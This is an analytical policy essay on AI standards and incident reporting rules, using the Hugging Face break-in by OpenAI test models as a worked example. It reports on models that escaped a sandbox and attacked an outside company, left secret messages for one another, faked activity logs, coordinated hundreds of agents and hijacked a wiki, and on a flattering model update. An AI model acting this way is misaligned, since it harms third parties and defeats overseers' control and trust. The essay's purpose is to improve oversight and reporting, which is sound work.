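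Defenders of the system can point out that legislators don't know enough to write these documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, despite its criticisms, agrees that government oversight would probably suffer from a lack of expertise. Outsiders also have some access. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 partner and liaison organisations on the AI committee, including trade unions, a consumer group and a network of equality bodies. Anyone in a member country can comment during an enquiry without joining a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). But commenting doesn't give them a vote, and under the emergency measures their comments may have no effect until the next version.

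The other usual defence, speed, is hard to accept here. CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the Act more than three years after the Commission's request, while the Code took about ten months from the appointment of its drafters. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Code didn't need the agreement of more than 30 countries' standards bodies. Public control didn't keep companies' interests out either. Campaign groups complained that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

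Critics feared that an industry-led committee would decide how much discrimination is acceptable. In prEN 18228 the committee left that decision to each provider, which gives industry even more control over it. Committees are well placed to say how to measure a difference in rejection rates, but a public authority should decide how large a difference the law allows. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards don't adequately address fundamental rights, so the Commission could set such limits itself. It could also insist on free access to the standards, though national standards bodies would then need to replace the income they earn from selling them.

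## Reporting AI incidents in a common format

Most duties in the AI Act aim to prevent harm, but the Act also requires companies to report some of the serious harm that happens anyway. Although a regulator can learn something from a single report in any format, it needs a hundred reports to use the same terms so that its staff can count the cases, compare them and notice when the same component keeps appearing.

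### Twelve complaints about hiring software

Suppose twelve employers discover that their hiring software has wrongly rejected parents returning to work. One records a software fault, another a discrimination complaint and a third a data problem, and only a few name the language model inside the software. An investigator who searched for any one of these terms would miss most of the cases. An agreed definition of an incident would let all twelve be counted together. A severity scale would separate them from trivial cases, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

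A system identifier, such as a model's name and version, would show whether the twelve products have something in common. Suppose nine of them contain the same version of one model. If one in five hiring products uses that version, nine or more of the twelve would have it by chance only about once in 16,000 times, so the investigator should examine the model first. But if three in four products use it, nine is the expected number. Identifiers are therefore much more useful alongside figures on how widely companies use each system.

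Investigators often struggle to trace a fault in an AI system to its source. Confidentiality clauses make this harder by keeping developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. The report covers a workshop that the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, held for 36 experts in December 2025.

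### When is it an incident?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't. It calls worse incidents "serious AI incidents" or "AI disasters".

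*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition and divides events into four stages. In the hiring example, the hazard is the model's tendency to treat a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability. It becomes a "situation" when an employer uses the software on real applicants. If the software then rejects a parent who is suitable for the job, the event is a near miss if a recruiter corrects the mistake in time and a harm event if nobody does.

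Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents. The OECD counts only harm events as incidents and would probably call a near miss a hazard. Wei and Heim use "hazard" to mean a fault in the model, so a database that combined reports using both sets of definitions would mix up faults and near misses.

Existing definitions differ in other ways, according to the workshop report. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud using a convincing fake video. Some participants wanted to count effects that have no single date or cause, such as rapid job losses.

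Whether the definition of an incident requires harm has a large effect on how many reports it covers. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A definition that required harm would have excluded that 82%, including any reports that revealed a danger before it hurt a patient. But a regulator that had to read every near miss could overlook the serious cases. The workshop report recommends a broad definition with graduated duties, so that companies must report severe incidents and can report near misses voluntarily. This seems the best solution because people can describe all incidents in the same terms without being legally required to report every one.

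### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025, sets out 29 criteria for reporting an incident, in eight groups: basic details such as the date and a description, the harm, the people and environment affected, the economic setting, the data and inputs, the model, its task and output, and any other information. Most are optional, so someone harmed by a chatbot can file a report without knowing how it was trained. But an investigator checking whether incidents share a component needs the technical details, which usually have to come from the developer.

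BSI, the British standards body, is taking comments on *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, a proposal to turn the framework into a formal international standard. More than 60 experts worked on the framework, with co-chairs from NIST, the European Commission and a Slovenian research institute, and 44 countries approved it. According to the proposal, without a standard, countries will write their own frameworks as reporting laws multiply, and aligning them later would be much harder.

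The standard would define the data in a report but leave each country to decide who must file one and what happens next. It also wouldn't require proof that the AI system caused the incident, because that is for investigators to determine. This makes early reporting easier, but a count of reports may include incidents that AI didn't cause.

The proposal doesn't exclude events that caused no harm, although the OECD's own definition of an incident does. Unless the committee that drafts the standard resolves this difference, two countries could use the same form and collect quite different events. The committee also has to produce a draft and get it through ISO's ballots, so companies will probably have to comply with several reporting laws before they have an international standard.

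### What the laws require

The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that it wants incident monitoring under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. The main laws still differ considerably:

| Rules | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
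| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same kinds of harm | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that have signed it | The AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
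| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Under Article 73, the hiring vendor would have to report if its software broke discrimination law, though the main rules for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a provider must report once it finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the details later. Wei and Heim recommend this approach for severe incidents so that a regulator can quickly decide whether to step in.

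Three of California's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that the three states' laws require little more than the date and a short summary, far less than the OECD's form.

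Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency office, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This may matter because a developer isn't always the first to notice what its model has done.

### Filling in the form for the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the sharing platform Hugging Face. The main parts of an OECD report might read:

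| Group | Entry |
|---|---|
| Basic details | Break-in by AI models under test, 11 July 2026 |
| Harm | Unauthorised access to a company's systems and the cost of responding; no known injuries |
| People and environment | Hugging Face, and possibly its customers and partners |
| Economic setting | Software industry; an internal test, not a product in use |
| Data and inputs | Tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability |
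| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased OpenAI model |
| Task and output | Security problems; the models chose their own actions without human approval |
| Other information | Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar events |

Even the date of the incident was hard to establish. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives 11 July, while The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* puts the escape in late July. A database that matched reports by date could count the incident twice.

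The field that identifies the model has a similar problem. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and described one unreleased model that was more capable, but Bloomberg counted three models. An unreleased model has no public name, so outsiders can't tell whether it was involved in other incidents. OpenAI could solve this by giving each internal model a permanent code. Investigators could then link reports about the same model without learning anything about how it works.

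Accounts also changed as the companies learned more. Fortune reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had updated its blog post to make clear that the cloud company Modal had not suffered a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the case mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", ones their developer didn't want, to solve hard tasks. Someone who searched only security incidents in September could have missed the case because OpenAI had by then reclassified it. A common form therefore needs to allow more than one category and include a dated record of corrections.

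The OECD already runs a monitor that uses software to classify incidents from news reports. Its entry *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) classifies the escapes as a hazard because the source article mentioned warnings but no harm. By then, the break-in at Hugging Face was more than a month old. The classification was sound for that article, but someone using the monitor to count incidents would need to check whether other entries covered the harm.

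### Did OpenAI have to report it?

A California state official told a hearing on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the category for deception could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three conditions: the models must have deceived their developer, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and the event must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, they thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, because OpenAI's test was meant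 to measure hacking, not deception.

Stronger evidence of deception emerged in late August, after the hearing, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could still reasonably say that this didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. But the definition requires a developer to settle difficult questions about deception and catastrophe before it knows whether it has to report. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reports are meant to produce the information that would answer those questions.

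A better trigger for reporting would be an event staff can confirm within hours, such as a model entering another company's systems without permission. It would also cover break-ins that did no damage. California's current law doesn't require reports of those break-ins, or of the theft of a model's weights unless a person is hurt. New York's law, which doesn't take effect until January 2027, would have the same gaps.

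OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the case was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI says an unreleased model was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general release, was also involved. If only unreleased models had been involved, the same break-in might have fallen outside the Act.

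The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the case better because it names cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline. But the five days start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points out that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing. A developer that monitors its models badly can therefore meet the deadline and still report late.

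Two other OpenAI cases show how unclear the European threshold is. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so it isn't obvious which deadline applied. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal incident report in the second case, "RubyGems", and that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

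*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October, two months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission's AI Office questioned the two companies about incidents that summer because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Even if the AI Office prevails, the Commission should state in its guidance that the Act covers an attack on an outside company, so that the next developer doesn't have to guess.

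### Preparing for incidents during tests

Laws that apply only after a model's release do not cover training and evaluation, a dangerous stage because developers often switch off safeguards to measure what the model can do. NIST addressed this stage in the autumn of 2026 with key practices for incident readiness and response.

Preparing for AI incidents involves more than reporting them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes the three activities in its title. In the Hugging Face case, sharing information would include warning other platforms about the attack, reporting would mean formally notifying an authority, and responding would mean shutting the models out and repairing the damage. Each activity needs different people and a different speed, so an engineer who can stop a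 test in five minutes probably shouldn't delay to work out whether California's definition applies.

A developer can prepare much of this before the test starts by deciding who may stop the test, which records to keep and how to reach an outside company at night. Staff also need practice. The Athens workshop report says that many organisations have plans they have never tried out, whereas aviation and nuclear operators rehearse emergencies regularly.

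NIST is also considering changes to SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) lists several roles an AI system can play in an incident. NIST's working definition covers AI as the victim or target. An AI system can also help an attacker, for example by writing more convincing phishing emails. At Hugging Face, AI models carried out the attack themselves, and a definition limited to AI as a victim would not cover that attack.

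### Learning or accountability

A reporting system can help an industry learn from mistakes or help a regulator hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems do both. People who expect a fine don't volunteer reports, while a promise of immunity leaves victims without redress. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for the two goals.

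Aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. Pilots and other staff report problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes their names from the reports, and with some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. American railways copied the model, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

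AI might well turn out more like the railways. Developers compete fiercely and don't like to reveal technical details. Their reports would also be hard to make anonymous. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but only a handful of companies could have written one about an unreleased model that broke into another company's network.

One good reason to make reports of severe incidents mandatory is that, under a voluntary system, a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that hides it. After OpenAI described the break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded its records. That scrutiny was reasonable, but it also gives other developers a reason to stay quiet. A legal requirement to report would make staying quiet risky too.

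Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to tell state attorneys general about data breaches. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have improved their security because they knew they would have to admit to a breach.

Liability remains an obstacle because a report could become evidence in court. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Legislators could protect the act of reporting without protecting the conduct reported. Hugging Face could then still sue over the break-in, but couldn't use the report itself as an admission of wrongdoing.

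### Secrecy and outside investigators

Even a full report needs checking. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the activity between 26 June and 13 July in the Hugging Face case, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. Their report is useful evidence of what the models did, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

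A government investigator could examine those questions without publishing everything it finds. As with the government's own tests, officials can keep unfixed flaws secret and still publish the date, the type of harm and whether the developer has fixed the problem. The Athens workshop report recommends a trusted intermediary, like those that banks and power companies use for cybersecurity, to collect sensitive reports and share the lessons without naming companies.

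Regulators must also be able to share what they receive. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict this, because a state emergency office may have neither the expertise nor the authority to handle a national security threat. The EU's law allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so an American agency could in principle learn about an American model from the Commission.

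### Estimating what nobody reported

Outside researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki, so a reporting system that depends on developers will miss some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins during tests, but silence from the other developers doesn't show that their models behaved better.

If there are two independent lists of incidents, one can estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a regulator has 40 incidents, a public database has 30, and 12 appear in both. The regulator has captured 12 of the 30 in the public database, or 40%. If it has captured the same share of all incidents, the total is

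N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 are missing.

This calculation depends on recognising when two reports describe the same event. If inconsistent names and dates hide half the matches, the overlap falls to 6 and the estimate doubles to 200. Common identifiers would prevent this mistake. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous cases such as Hugging Face will probably be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

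Collecting reports from more kinds of people would fill some of the gaps. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. By analogy, a rejected applicant would be more likely to complain to the hotel chain than to the developer of the underlying model. A common form would be most useful if the chain could pass the complaint to its vendor, and the vendor to the developer, without anyone rewriting it.

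Vague rules also lead to under-reporting. American carmakers avoided reporting defects to regulators by denying that the defects concerned safety, and one later recalled its vehicles over the same problems. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the decryption key.

### From a report to a new test

When states closed the encryption loophole in their rules for reporting data breaches, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Better reporting rules had a measurable benefit in this case, although it concerned data security rather than AI.

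In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. The company said it had no specific evaluation for this before launch and would add one to its release process. The complaints spread largely through social media. With a common reporting format, other developers could have seen the problem described in comparable terms and checked their own models.

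The Hugging Face case suggests also testing whether a model stays inside its permitted environment when a task is very hard. Reporting how often models try to leave would help developers decide how many runs such a test needs. If a model tries to escape in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a test with 100 runs has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing the behaviour. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

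The details of the incident matter as much as the number of attempts. Around 1,200 agents found the message board that some of them had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Evaluators who tested one agent at a time could run it thousands of times without seeing this cooperation, so they would need to run many agents together in an environment that cannot reach real companies.

Standards bodies could then add the lesson to their guidance. NIST, for example, could advise developers, in its practices for training and evaluation, to watch for communication between agents during tests. The ISO committee could add a field for the number of agents involved. The next developer to report such an incident would then have to give that number, which investigators of the Hugging Face case had to work out afterwards.
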